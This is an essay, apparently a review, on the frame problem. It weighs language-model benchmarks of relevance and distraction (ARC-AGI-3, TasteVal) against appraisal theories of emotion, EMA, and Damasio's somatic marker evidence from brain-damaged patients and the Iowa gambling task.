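To find out why, Kukreja and colleagues examined five base models, which are trained only on prediction. Attention heads that attend to the kind of answer the question requires largely gave little attention to the unrelated text. Other heads shifted some of their attention to it. The right answer lost support mainly because these heads then contributed less from the question itself, as one would expect when attention weights must add up to 1. When the researchers stopped about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending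 to the added text, they recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. Prediction training had thus produced some ability to select what is relevant, along with a fairly small number of heads that interfere with it.

### How well language models ignore what doesn't matter

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* describes a direct test of the frame problem. Each of 13 models acted as a city guide and received ten facts, such as that there is an old café on the street, that trains are running late, and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. It had to suggest a route to the library and explain which facts mattered. It then received the new information that the path near the café was closed and that the user also wanted to take a train to a museum. The café and the late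 trains had hardly mattered before, but this information made them relevant.

Each model answered five times, and each answer could earn up to 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while several small models scored 10 or less. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. A more basic problem is that the models received ten preselected facts about the city and were told to sort them by relevance. Dennett's robots failed at an earlier point, since nobody had told R1 that it needed to sort facts at all.

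Tests with distracting text come closer to measuring whether a model can judge relevance, because the model has to notice that some of the text is useless. In 2023, researchers found that one irrelevant sentence could make language models fail simple arithmetic problems. Models have improved a lot since then, but irrelevant text still affects their performance in newer tests.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, random chat histories or misleading text written for the task to questions from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with random documents and by 38% with misleading text. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell by 81% with misleading text. The 81% figure exaggerates the damage because the paper uses the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The small model's arithmetic mean fell by 45%, from 48.5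 to 26.8. These models date from 2025. The misleading text also tests resistance to deception as much as it tests relevance judgment.

In a cleaner test, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four datasets. Eight models each answered every question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any dataset. Its success rate on individual questions changed more, but gains on some questions offset losses on others. After a correction for chance, its success rate moved by 1.4 to 4.9 points per question, depending on the dataset, and fell by 4 to 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The worst model lost 53 points by the latter measure. More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

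Irrelevant text may sometimes distract a model because the model has learned to predict well. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that unrelated text generally made models worse at answering questions about an image, and more so when the prompt presented the text as possibly related to the image. In ordinary writing, the text just before a question is usually relevant to it, so there is some reason for a model that predicts such writing to use that text. A person would probably also try to use a page of background from an examiner. This reasoning doesn't justify a model changing its answer because of made-up words.

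### Unfamiliar games

In the tests so far, a question tells the model what to find out. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, removes much of that help (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, words or familiar symbols. The player must discover what the controls do, which of the 4,096 cells matter, and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. A player who takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for that level.

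At least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it completely. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found two revealing kinds of failure among that spring's models:

- **Noticing a fact without seeing what it is for.** In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 soon discovered that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never put these together to copy the target picture.
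- **Mistaking the situation.** Models took new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

The first failure occurs within a context, while the second is a failure to recognise which context one is in. Both were soon overcome. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the test software had been deleting the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest moves. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that in September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with its developer's memory features and, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November,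 ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Better memory explains part of this rise, and nobody reports adding anything like emotion to achieve it. Without its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. In that version, the model keeps only the notes it writes, so it has to judge in advance which facts will matter later. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from a weakness in judging relevance.

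The games are also much smaller than the world. ARC Prize notes that their rules and goals are fixed and closed-ended. A designer put nearly everything on the screen for a reason, and nothing outside the game can interrupt play. The models also had some help with evaluation, since their instructions said that the goal was to win and the game moved on when they completed a level. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) points out that scores on such benchmarks don't show how a player found what mattered, and describes a set of recordings of people thinking aloud as they play.

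### Choosing experiments

Research is more open-ended, because countless experiments are possible and most would teach very little. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. The model receives an AI research problem, such as how to select training data, and 40 hours on one computer chip. It proposes an experiment, a separate AI system writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the results and proposes the next one. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

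So a language model can find useful experiments among many useless ones. But each problem came with a score for the latest attempt, which is a value signal from outside. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores on four of the problems, and Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models nearly always responded by building their own measure of progress. If the drop is real, it favors the view that a value signal helps over the view that prediction is enough.

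Models were also worse than the experts at judging which results were meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on, which TasteVal doesn't test. It had models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. But this measures agreement with human preferences, and the researchers may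 sometimes be wrong about which proposal would work out better.

### Whether models borrow relevance from people

Defenders of emotion can answer that language models learned relevance partly from human feelings, because people with feelings wrote the text the models were trained to predict. Someone who writes about a robot in a room with a bomb mentions the bomb, because bombs frighten people, and seldom mentions how many times the robot's wheels turn. A model that predicts such writing will learn to mention the bomb too. On this argument, affect guided the writers' choice of what to mention, and the model only copies that choice.

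Much of what language models have learned about relevance very likely came from people whose judgments depended on affect. But an agent may be able to use a skill without having what first produced it. An apprentice electrician may learn to check that the power is off from a teacher who once had a terrible shock, and can follow the habit without ever having been afraid. If models can learn relevance in the same way, an agent can judge it without affect of its own, at least in situations people have already faced.

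The argument is stronger for situations that nobody has written about. If models had only borrowed their sense of relevance from human writing, they should fail in such situations. Earlier models did fail this way when they mistook new games for Tetris, but their successors now play the same games with fewer actions than most people. People designed these games, and the models may still use problem-solving habits they picked up from human writing. Even so, a general ability to find what matters in a new situation is most of what people wanted from a solution to the frame problem.

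Prediction can also pick out relevant information without human guidance. A network that learns to forecast rain from weather stations will give weight to falling pressure upwind because doing so improves its forecasts. Someone chose to install the barometers, but nobody had to tell the network which readings matter on which days. This shows that predictive relevance doesn't depend on feelings borrowed from people. It doesn't show whether predictive relevance is enough for an agent that has to act.

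### Why predicting well may not be enough for acting well

Suppose one room in a thousand contains a bomb, and a faint ticking can be heard in exactly those rooms. The walls come in eight equally common shades and always match the door. Learning to predict the walls from the door reduces a robot's prediction error by 3 bits per room. Learning to predict the bomb from the ticking reduces it by only about 0.011 bits, because bombs are so rare. Prediction training would therefore reward learning about the walls more than 250 times as much. But with the same payoffs for pulling out the wagon as before, checking for ticking is worth 1 per room and knowing the shade is worth nothing.

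A large enough network would learn both lessons, but prediction error doesn't determine which one it should use when it acts. Language models can avoid this problem because the goal can be part of the text. If the prompt includes the robot's goal of recovering its battery undamaged, the most likely continuation is what a sensible person with that goal would do, which includes listening for ticking. The model then ranks actions by how likely such a person would be to take them, and doesn't need to represent how good the actions are.

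That is the best argument for doing without a value signal, and it works as long as the model has learned from people with similar goals. It is weaker for goals that nobody has pursued or written about, because there is little behaviour to predict. A model may also predict sensible behaviour by internally estimating how good each option would be, in which case prediction training would have produced a value signal. Whether this happens depends on what goes on inside the model.

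### Comparing models before and after reward training

The success of the best models on ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal can't show that prediction alone is enough, because deployed models usually go through further training after learning to predict text. This training rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check, though it doesn't guarantee a value signal in the finished model. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that, as of March 2026, base models that don't reason at length before answering still did badly even on ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest set of puzzles in the series.

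A fair test would compare the same model at each stage of its training. The frame-problem benchmark contains a small comparison of this kind. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 averaged 5.4 points out of 60 as a base model and 27.8 after training to follow instructions. But the base model sometimes scored 0, and a base model may simply continue a prompt instead of answering it, so the difference may have little to do with relevance. A better comparison would have these features:

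- The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, so that a base model needs no practice in answering questions.
- They measure how much relevant facts help as well as how much irrelevant ones hurt, since a model that ignored everything would never get distracted.
- They test the model after it has learned to imitate good answers and again after reward training, to separate the effects of the two.
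- They include cases where predictive relevance and relevance to action differ, as with the walls and the bomb, and some cases unlike anything in the training text.

If prediction is enough to learn relevance, the base model should already do about as well as the later versions trained from it. If an agent needs something that only reward provides, performance should improve at the reward stage, mostly in the cases about action. If models only repeat judgments of relevance from their training data, every version should fail in the unfamiliar cases.

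Zhang and colleagues have done part of this. They read off answer probabilities for base models and their further-trained versions, with 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text before each question:

| Model | Accuracy without the added text | Average change per question (points) | Drop on the worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5% | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, further trained | 73.8% | 6.3 | 21.3 |
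| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5% | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, further trained | 78.5% | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Further training made both models *more* sensitive to irrelevant text. In a third model, Olmo-3, sensitivity rose substantially when the model learned to imitate good answers, and rose again when it learned from people's preferences between answers. This may be because such training teaches a model to respond to whatever the user's messages contain. These results count against the idea that models learn to ignore irrelevant things from reward training. They don't show whether reward training helps models find relevant things or act on them.

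The effect also seems to depend on what is rewarded. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in two ways and tested it with misleading text. Its average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when they rewarded only correct final answers, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded it for identifying the helpful information.

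## Whether emotion itself depends on a judgment of relevance

Someone who finds a bomb in a room becomes frightened and then thinks of little else. On de Sousa's view, the fear makes the bomb stand out from the wallpaper. But to fear the bomb, the person must already have registered it as dangerous, and that looks like a judgment of relevance. If every emotion starts from such a judgment, emotion can't explain how people pick out the relevant facts in the first place, though it might still help once they have done so by other means.

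### Appraisal before emotion

According to appraisal theories, the leading theories of emotion for several decades, a judgment comes before the emotion. This judgment, called an appraisal, is an evaluation of an event against a person's goals and abilities, and most of these theories hold that it causes the emotion. The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus introduced the term in this sense in the 1960s.

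Lazarus held that emotions arise from how people interpret their relationship to their surroundings. When an airline cancels a flight, a passenger on her way to a wedding is upset, and a passenger who was dreading a meeting is relieved. A man who isn't travelling feels nothing, because the cancellation affects nothing he wants. The wedding guest then books a train, reappraises her situation and feels better.

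The psychologist Robert Zajonc objected that many emotional reactions are too fast and automatic to need such an evaluation. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005), in *A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion*, reply that the dispute was largely about how to define emotion and cognition. They think people can appraise an event by innate reaction, learned association or conscious reasoning, and only the last is slow. If so, a fast emotion can still depend on a fast judgment of relevance.

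Klaus Scherer's version of the theory divides appraisal into a series of checks. Here is how they would apply to a man who is working at his desk when he smells smoke:

1. **Relevance.** Is the event new, is it pleasant or unpleasant in itself, and does it bear on his goals or needs? The smell is sudden and nasty, and he doesn't want his house to burn down.
2. **Implications.** What caused it, what will probably happen, and how urgent is it? It could be toast or it could be the wiring.
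3. **Coping potential.** Can he put the fire out, or live with the damage?
4. **Normative significance.** Did he leave the toaster on, and what will his family think of him?

The relevance check comes first because working out the causes and consequences of every event would be wasteful. Sander and colleagues call it a "first selective filter". The brain works on all the checks at once, but a later check can't reach a firm result until the earlier ones have. Sander and colleagues reserve the word "emotion" for a period in which most of a person's systems, such as thinking, bodily arousal and facial expression, change together in response to an event the person has evaluated as relevant to a major concern.

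On that definition, emotion can't come before the judgment of relevance. But a defender of affect can accept the sequence and point out that the pleasantness check comes early. Once the man registers the smell as nasty, his heart speeds up, he wants to back away and he starts to feel bad, all before he has worked out what the smell means for his goals. So a simple kind of valence is part of how he detects relevance, even if a full emotion such as fear comes later.

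The check against goals is harder to explain, and Sander and colleagues call it "rather badly understood". It requires comparing an event's possible consequences with a large number of expectations. To see that smoke matters to him, the man needs some idea of what smoke leads to, although working out consequences belongs mainly to the next stage. The checks run in parallel, so a rough guess could be ready in time. But the smoke has countless possible consequences, such as a slightly greyer ceiling, and something must bring the important ones to mind, which is the frame problem again. Scherer's theory places the judgment of relevance before the emotion without explaining how people make it.

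### The amygdala as a relevance detector

Neuroscientists long associated the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, mainly with fear. Sander, Grafman and Zalla (2003), in *The Human Amygdala*, proposed that it detects relevance more generally. In this theory, an event is relevant if it significantly helps or harms a creature's goals, needs or well-being (Zalla and Sperduti, 2013), so both threats and meals are relevant.

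The proposal fits evidence that the amygdala's response to the same kind of thing can vary. *Lateralized interactive social content and valence processing within the human amygdala* cites studies in which the response changed with the context, the personal impact of what people saw, and their motivational state. A detector that responded only to fixed signs of danger wouldn't vary in this way.

Defenders of emotion may welcome this theory, since the amygdala is one of the brain areas that Damasio thinks produce emotion. But the theory doesn't determine whether the emotion or the judgment of relevance comes first. The amygdala could be making an appraisal that then causes an emotion, or it could be the part of an emotion that finds what is relevant, and the same brain activity fits both descriptions. The theory also needs to explain how the brain selects information about context. If the amygdala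 responds differently to a snake in a zoo and a snake in a tent, it must get information about the setting from somewhere.

### A pigeon, an umbrella and a computer model

Designers of a computer model of emotion must specify what an emotion depends on. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, describe a program that derives emotions from a plan. The program represents facts, actions with their preconditions and effects, and how good or bad and how likely various outcomes are. Perception and reasoning build this representation of the situation, sometimes slowly. Appraisal then evaluates it quickly and automatically, and again whenever it changes.

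Marsella and Gratch illustrate the model with an accident in their laboratory. They were filming two actors when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor looked surprised and then afraid, stepped back, raised her umbrella to hit the bird, lowered the umbrella, and moved forward, smiling and concerned for the bird.

A simplified calculation shows how a model like this could produce the sequence. An injury to the actor has a value of −100 and an injury to the bird has a value of −20, and the strength of the reaction to each is its value multiplied by its probability.

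- **The bird approaches.** The actor thinks there is a 50% chance that it will hurt her. The result is 0.5 × −100 = −50, which produces strong fear.
- **She raises the umbrella.** In Marsella and Gratch's example, a blow has an 80% chance of stopping the bird. If she plans to strike, her risk of injury falls to 10% and the result to −10, so her fear fades.
- **She sees that it is only a lost pigeon.** The risk to her without striking falls to 1%, or −1. But a blow would have an 80% chance of injuring the bird, or −16. Concern for the bird now outweighs fear, and she lowers the umbrella.

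EMA's calculation works because its picture of the situation contains the right facts. Marsella and Gratch included that the actor was uninjured, that she had an umbrella and had raised it, and that the bird was approaching and close enough to hit. They left out the colour of the umbrella and the number of chairs in the room. That was sensible, since they wanted to explain how emotions change, not how people find relevant facts. But EMA appraises everything in its working memory, which is fast only if the memory is small and something has already filled it with things worth appraising.

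If Dennett's first robot, R1, ran EMA, its plan would connect pulling out the wagon with recovering the battery, and it would have something like hope. It would have no fear, because nothing in the plan connects that action with moving the bomb. Fear would follow at once if the plan included that connection, so in EMA the robot has to infer the connection before it can have the fear.

After the first appraisal in EMA, fear makes the program look for ways to cope, and this determines which plans and facts it considers next. The actor may have thought of her umbrella as a weapon only because she was afraid. So in this model emotion helps select what is relevant, but it starts from a selection that something else has made.

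### Ransom's circularity argument

Appraisal theorists make relevance come first by how they explain emotion. Ransom reaches a similar conclusion about the between-context problem without relying on their theories. The target is the claim that people recognise which situation they are in by attending to whatever carries an emotional mark, such as one of Damasio's somatic markers. Ransom argues roughly as follows:

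1. To recognise a situation, a person must pick out the features that identify it.
2. On the view in question, these are the features with a positive or negative mark.
3. Most things have both kinds of mark, and which one applies depends on the situation. A knife is useful when one is making supper and frightening in the hand of an attacker.
4. The person must therefore recognise the situation before the right mark can become active.
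5. So the marks can't be how the person recognises the situation.

Some emotional reactions are to a combination of things rather than to any one of them. Ransom borrows an example from Darwin, who observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards are. A person who had stored one emotional mark for soup and another for beards would have no reason to feel disgust at the combination.

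Ransom adds that emotion can't even help with the between-context problem. If marks need a context before they can become active, some other mechanism must supply that context, and that mechanism alone solves the problem.

The argument is strong against fixed marks on separate objects, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A reaction can depend on the situation without the person first recognising the situation. A ringing phone seems loud in a library and faint at a concert, even if the listener hasn't first identified the place. A knife coming towards one's chest looks different from a knife on a chopping board. Fear could be a response to the whole arrangement, and disgust a response to soup in a beard, without the person classifying the scene first.

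People couldn't learn a separate reaction to every arrangement, since even 20 features, each present or absent, can combine in over a million ways. They would have to generalise from the arrangements they had met, as neural networks do. This reply also fails when the important part of the context isn't in view. Ransom points out that the prospect of a test feels very different to someone who has studied and someone who hasn't. The exam room looks the same to both. Something other than fear must remind the second student that they haven't studied, because the fear depends on remembering this.

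In *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, Barth (2024) defends the more general principle that nothing context-dependent can play more than a trivial part in a solution. He accepts that emotions are integral to thinking but concludes that they can't help here. The principle seems too strong. Dreyfus found no signs in human life whose meaning never varies, and if he was right, Barth's principle would leave people with almost nothing to recognise contexts by, yet they do recognise them. The words "bank", "deposit" and "interest" are each ambiguous, but a sentence containing all three is probably about money. Clues that each depend on context can therefore settle the context together. Barth could answer that the solution is then the process that settles the context, and the clues are only its input. Emotion would still have a role as one clue among many, though a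 much smaller role than de Sousa claimed.

### Fast alarms and slow corrections

Some emotional reactions may not depend on context. Ransom considers a rabbit that flees from a swooping hawk whatever it was doing before. Ransom argues that such reactions don't help much with the frame problem, because few things are as consistently bad for people as hawks are for rabbits, and because a reflex isn't the flexible intelligence that the problem is about.

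The second reason is weaker if the alarm only begins the process. Sander and colleagues think emotion evolved partly to separate the stimulus from the response, which gives the animal time to choose a better response. The actor raised her umbrella but didn't hit the pigeon. She seems to have reacted to something large and sudden, then corrected herself when she had taken in more. A coarse alarm like this responds to few features, so it doesn't have to wait for context. It is often wrong, but its mistakes do little harm if a correction follows soon enough.

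De Sousa thought emotions work by imitating the "encapsulation" of perception, which means that knowledge from elsewhere in the mind can't affect the process. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. Majeed argues that emotions can make things stand out whether or not they are encapsulated, and cites evidence that fear can arise either way. Encapsulation saves some time, but its main effect is to stop a person's beliefs from overriding the emotion. This protects a useful fear from distraction, but it also explains why someone can keep fearing a neighbour's dog that they believe is harmless.

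Majeed adds that encapsulation limits the background knowledge a process uses but not the sensory information it receives. Something must still pick out the noise in the alley from everything else the person can hear and see.

These points make it hard to argue that emotion alone solves the between-context problem. An encapsulated fear can avoid Ransom's circle because it doesn't use knowledge of the context, but for the same reason, a knife in a play may trigger it just as an attacker's knife would. A fear that draws on knowledge can differ between the two cases, but then something has to select that knowledge. Majeed notes that a robot choosing what to do about a bomb probably needs to recall possible escape routes and how hard bombs are to defuse.

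The best reply combines the two kinds of emotion, so that attention and appraisal correct each other. Sander and colleagues describe such a loop. A person must pay a little attention to something before appraising it, and pays it more if it proves relevant. The loop might work like this for the shopper in the earthquake. The chance of an earthquake at that moment starts at, say, 1 in 1,000. Then the jars on the shelf rattle, which is 50 times as likely in an earthquake as otherwise. The chance rises to 50 / (50 + 999), or about 5%, which is too low to make her run but high enough to make her uneasy and look around. She sees the ceiling lights swinging, which is 200 times as likely in an earthquake as otherwise, and the chance rises to 10,000 / (10,000 + 999), or about 91%.

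Her unease came before she knew what situation she was in, and it helped her find out. So emotion doesn't always depend on knowing the context first. But unease alone can't explain why she looked at the lights rather than the price of the jam. She looked there because she knew, or had learned without noticing, what happens in earthquakes. Emotion can prompt a person to reconsider the situation and keep the question open, while knowledge determines where they look for the answer. A plain value signal could provide the same prompt.

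### Being quick and being right

Even if emotion can start the process without knowing the context, one can still ask what makes its choice good. The philosopher María Inés Silenzi (2018), in *El Problema de Marco y la aptitud de las emociones para resolver*, connects this question with Dreyfus's regress, in which choosing a rule always requires another rule.

Catherine Elgin and Christopher Hookway think emotions remove the need for these further rules, because a salient fact strikes a person as important and they act without asking how they know it is. Hookway compares this with a puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but people expect those first examined after that date to be green rather than blue. Hookway suggests that people are comfortable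 generalising that all emeralds are green and uncomfortable generalising that all are grue, and that it is reasonable to rely on this feeling even though they can't state a rule behind it.

Feelings may well stop the regress, but so would anything automatic. Silenzi reports the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that understanding a task triggers the right rule without a decision or a higher rule, a mechanism that involves no emotion. The philosopher Daniel Dohrn asks why emotions should fill the gap that reason leaves better than a random process would. Markus Wild's deeper objection is that people who say they can trust their emotions because the emotions feel right assume what they were supposed to show. If they appeal to past success, they assume that the successes were real, which a sceptic would also question. Silenzi concludes that emotions only move the regress elsewhere.

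Wild's objection matters more to someone trying to convince a sceptic that relying on emotion is justified than to someone asking how people judge relevance or how to build a robot that does. A fire alarm can work without anyone first proving that it is reliable, and the people who install it can test whether it responds to fires more often than to burnt toast. Dohrn's question can also be answered by testing. Evolution and learning could make emotions better than chance, and one can measure whether they have done so in a given situation.

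*The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (Silenzi, 2026) distinguishes finding what is relevant promptly from finding what is adequate to the task. Silenzi concludes that emotions secure promptness, by reducing the number of things a person considers, but don't guarantee adequacy. The distinction is useful, but promptness alone is easy to achieve, since tossing a coin, one of Wild's alternatives to emotion, is at least as fast. Defenders of emotion's role don't have to show that it guarantees adequacy, but they do need to show that it finds relevant things more often than an equally fast method without emotion.

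### Evidence that could decide the order

If emotion means a full state such as fear of a bomb, it does not seem to be what first picks out the relevant facts. But crude affective reactions to a few simple features can signal that something may matter before a person knows what is going on, and emotion then influences what the person examines next. Contrary to Ransom, affect therefore helps with the between-context problem, though it cannot solve it.

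To test this, Sander and colleagues propose looking for Scherer's sequence in the timing of brain activity. But Marsella and Gratch warn that models with several interacting processes can fit almost any order of events. For example, three models fit the 2.6-second pigeon episode. Scherer could say that the actor checked relevance, then implications, then her ability to cope, and finally social norms. Marsella and Gratch say that all the checks ran together and only looked sequential because facts about the bird arrived one after another. A third model, by Craig Smith and Leslie Kirby, attributes the surprise to quick associations and the later concern to slower reasoning.

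Interventions would be more informative. An experimenter could teach people that a dull grey key in a cluttered picture is worth money, which makes it relevant without making it frightening or pretty. The experimenter could then weaken their affective reactions, or induce an emotion that has nothing to do with the key, and record where they look:

| Order of explanation | If affective reactions are weaker | If people feel an unrelated emotion |
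|---|---|---|
| Relevance comes first | They find the key as quickly as before and keep looking at it | They still find the key first |
| Affect comes first | They find the key no sooner than any other object | They look first at things that fit the emotion |
| Each affects the other | They find the key but soon look away | They find the key but are more easily distracted afterwards |

The experiment would be hard to do well in people. Calming the body wouldn't be enough, because on Damasio's account the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without the body taking part. And if the amygdala both judges relevance and helps produce emotion, anything that weakens one function is likely to weaken the other. In a program like EMA, an engineer can let appraisal continue but stop its results from affecting what the program considers next, then see which relevant facts the program misses.

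## What studies of brain damage and attention show

Injury and illness sometimes come close to switching off people's emotions, which experimenters can't do. Researchers can then see whether those people still find what is relevant. Damasio based the somatic marker theory on patients whose emotions had faded after brain damage. If people use emotion to pick out what is relevant, such patients should overlook important facts or get lost among unimportant ones.

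### Elliot

Damasio's best-known patient, Elliot, had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of his brain after a tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review of Damasio's theory by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), reports that Elliot could no longer plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Yet tests of his working memory, attention, mental flexibility and social knowledge found nothing wrong, and he scored above average on many tests. Damasio's group later found that Elliot and similar patients had difficulty expressing and experiencing emotion, and Damasio concluded that this caused their bad decisions. But the brain damage could have caused both problems separately, so finding them together doesn't show that one caused the other.

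In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes how some of the bad decisions came about. When Elliot had to sort documents at work, he might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to arrange them by date, by size or by their bearing on the case. Or he might start reading one and carry on all day. Another patient with similar damage, offered two dates for his next appointment, spent most of half an hour comparing them, taking into account his other engagements and the likely weather. When the staff finally told him to come on the second date, he simply agreed.

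The man choosing between two dates doesn't seem to have overlooked anything. The weather and his other engagements do bear on when to travel, but he couldn't tell when he had thought about them enough. In Linquist and Bartol's terms, his case supports the Search Hypothesis rather than the Relevance Hypothesis. Elliot's day of reading looks more like a failure to recognize what was relevant, because he lost sight of what the sorting was for.

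In the laboratory, Elliot could think of plenty of sensible ways to handle an imaginary social problem. After one such session he remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Ransom infers from results like this that emotion plays a role only in situations that directly involve the person reasoning. Another possible explanation is that Elliot did well partly because he had less need to judge relevance himself, since whoever writes a laboratory problem has already picked out the facts that matter and left out thousands that don't.

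### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group wanted a laboratory test that these patients would fail. In the Iowa gambling task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give the payoffs card by card:

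| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of those ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Players don't know the payoffs or how long the game will last. The experimenter tells them only that some decks are worse than others and that they should avoid the worst ones.

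In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tried the game on six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and on 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. Elliot played several times and never improved. A later version reversed the payoffs, so that the good decks had larger immediate losses but even larger occasional wins. Patients did badly on this version too, which suggests that they weren't simply greedy for wins or indifferent to losses.

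The researchers then measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Patients and healthy players both reacted after winning or losing. Only the healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they took a card, and they reacted more strongly before taking one from a bad deck. Bechara, Tranel and Damasio suggested in 1996 that the patients lacked signals that would have marked the value of each choice. They thought the same signals would strengthen attention to whatever is relevant to the decision, but skin conductance doesn't measure attention.

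The best-known experiment, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), tested whether these reactions came before knowledge. Bechara and colleagues interrupted ten healthy players and six patients, first after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked what they knew and felt about the game. Healthy players went through four stages:

| Stage | Average starting point | What the player could say |
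|---|---|---|
| Pre-punishment | First card | Nothing about losses, having had none |
| Pre-hunch | About card 10 | No idea what was going on |
| Hunch | About card 50 | A guess about which decks were good or bad |
| Conceptual | About card 80 | A clear account of which decks were good and bad |

Bechara and colleagues reported that during the pre-hunch stage, healthy players began to sweat before bad choices and to prefer the good decks. About three in ten healthy players played well without ever reaching the conceptual stage, while half the patients reached it and still played badly. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people toward good choices before they know why those choices are good, and that knowledge without these signals may not be enough.

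Even if they were right, the game hardly tests relevance judgment. The player has only four options, all in plain view, and sees every win and loss in dollars. The instructions say that the decks differ in quality. The player doesn't have to recall the right fact from among thousands. The patients who could name the bad decks had already found the relevant fact but still had trouble using it to choose.

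### What players knew, and when

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had volunteered. The 1997 experimenters had asked very general questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and asked another 20 to rate each deck, estimate its wins, losses and average result, and say which deck they would choose if they had to stick to one.

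Maia and McClelland also changed the standard for a good choice, judging each one by what the player had seen so far. The bad decks pay better at first, so a player who prefers them early on is following the evidence. Every time they asked, most students already knew that one of the two best decks was best, and their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. Of the students who seemed to be playing well on purpose, only one did not give numbers that justified her choices, and she could explain them in words. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 data on good choices before a hunch were not statistically significant.

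Given these results, the game is no longer evidence for unconscious markers, since anyone who chose well could have done so from conscious knowledge. Players might even have sweated before a bad choice because they knew it was bad. But the results don't show that conscious knowledge guided the players, since people may be able to report what they know when asked and still choose in some other way.

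Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory was about emotion, which can be conscious or unconscious, so early knowledge doesn't contradict it. They also asked why the patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat, if knowledge causes sweating. Maia and McClelland answer that knowledge normally leads to both action and sweating, and the damage may cut the path to both. The missing sweat would then be a second symptom of the damage, not the cause of the bad choices. The game can't distinguish the two accounts. Dunn and colleagues add that Bechara and colleagues' reply retreats from earlier claims about unconscious signals and makes the theory hard to tell apart from its rivals.

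Researchers also disagree about what the sweating means. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, and still chose them. Sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. But if sweating increases before choices from both good and bad decks, players can't use it to tell which deck to take. They would need another signal for that, and nobody had measured one.

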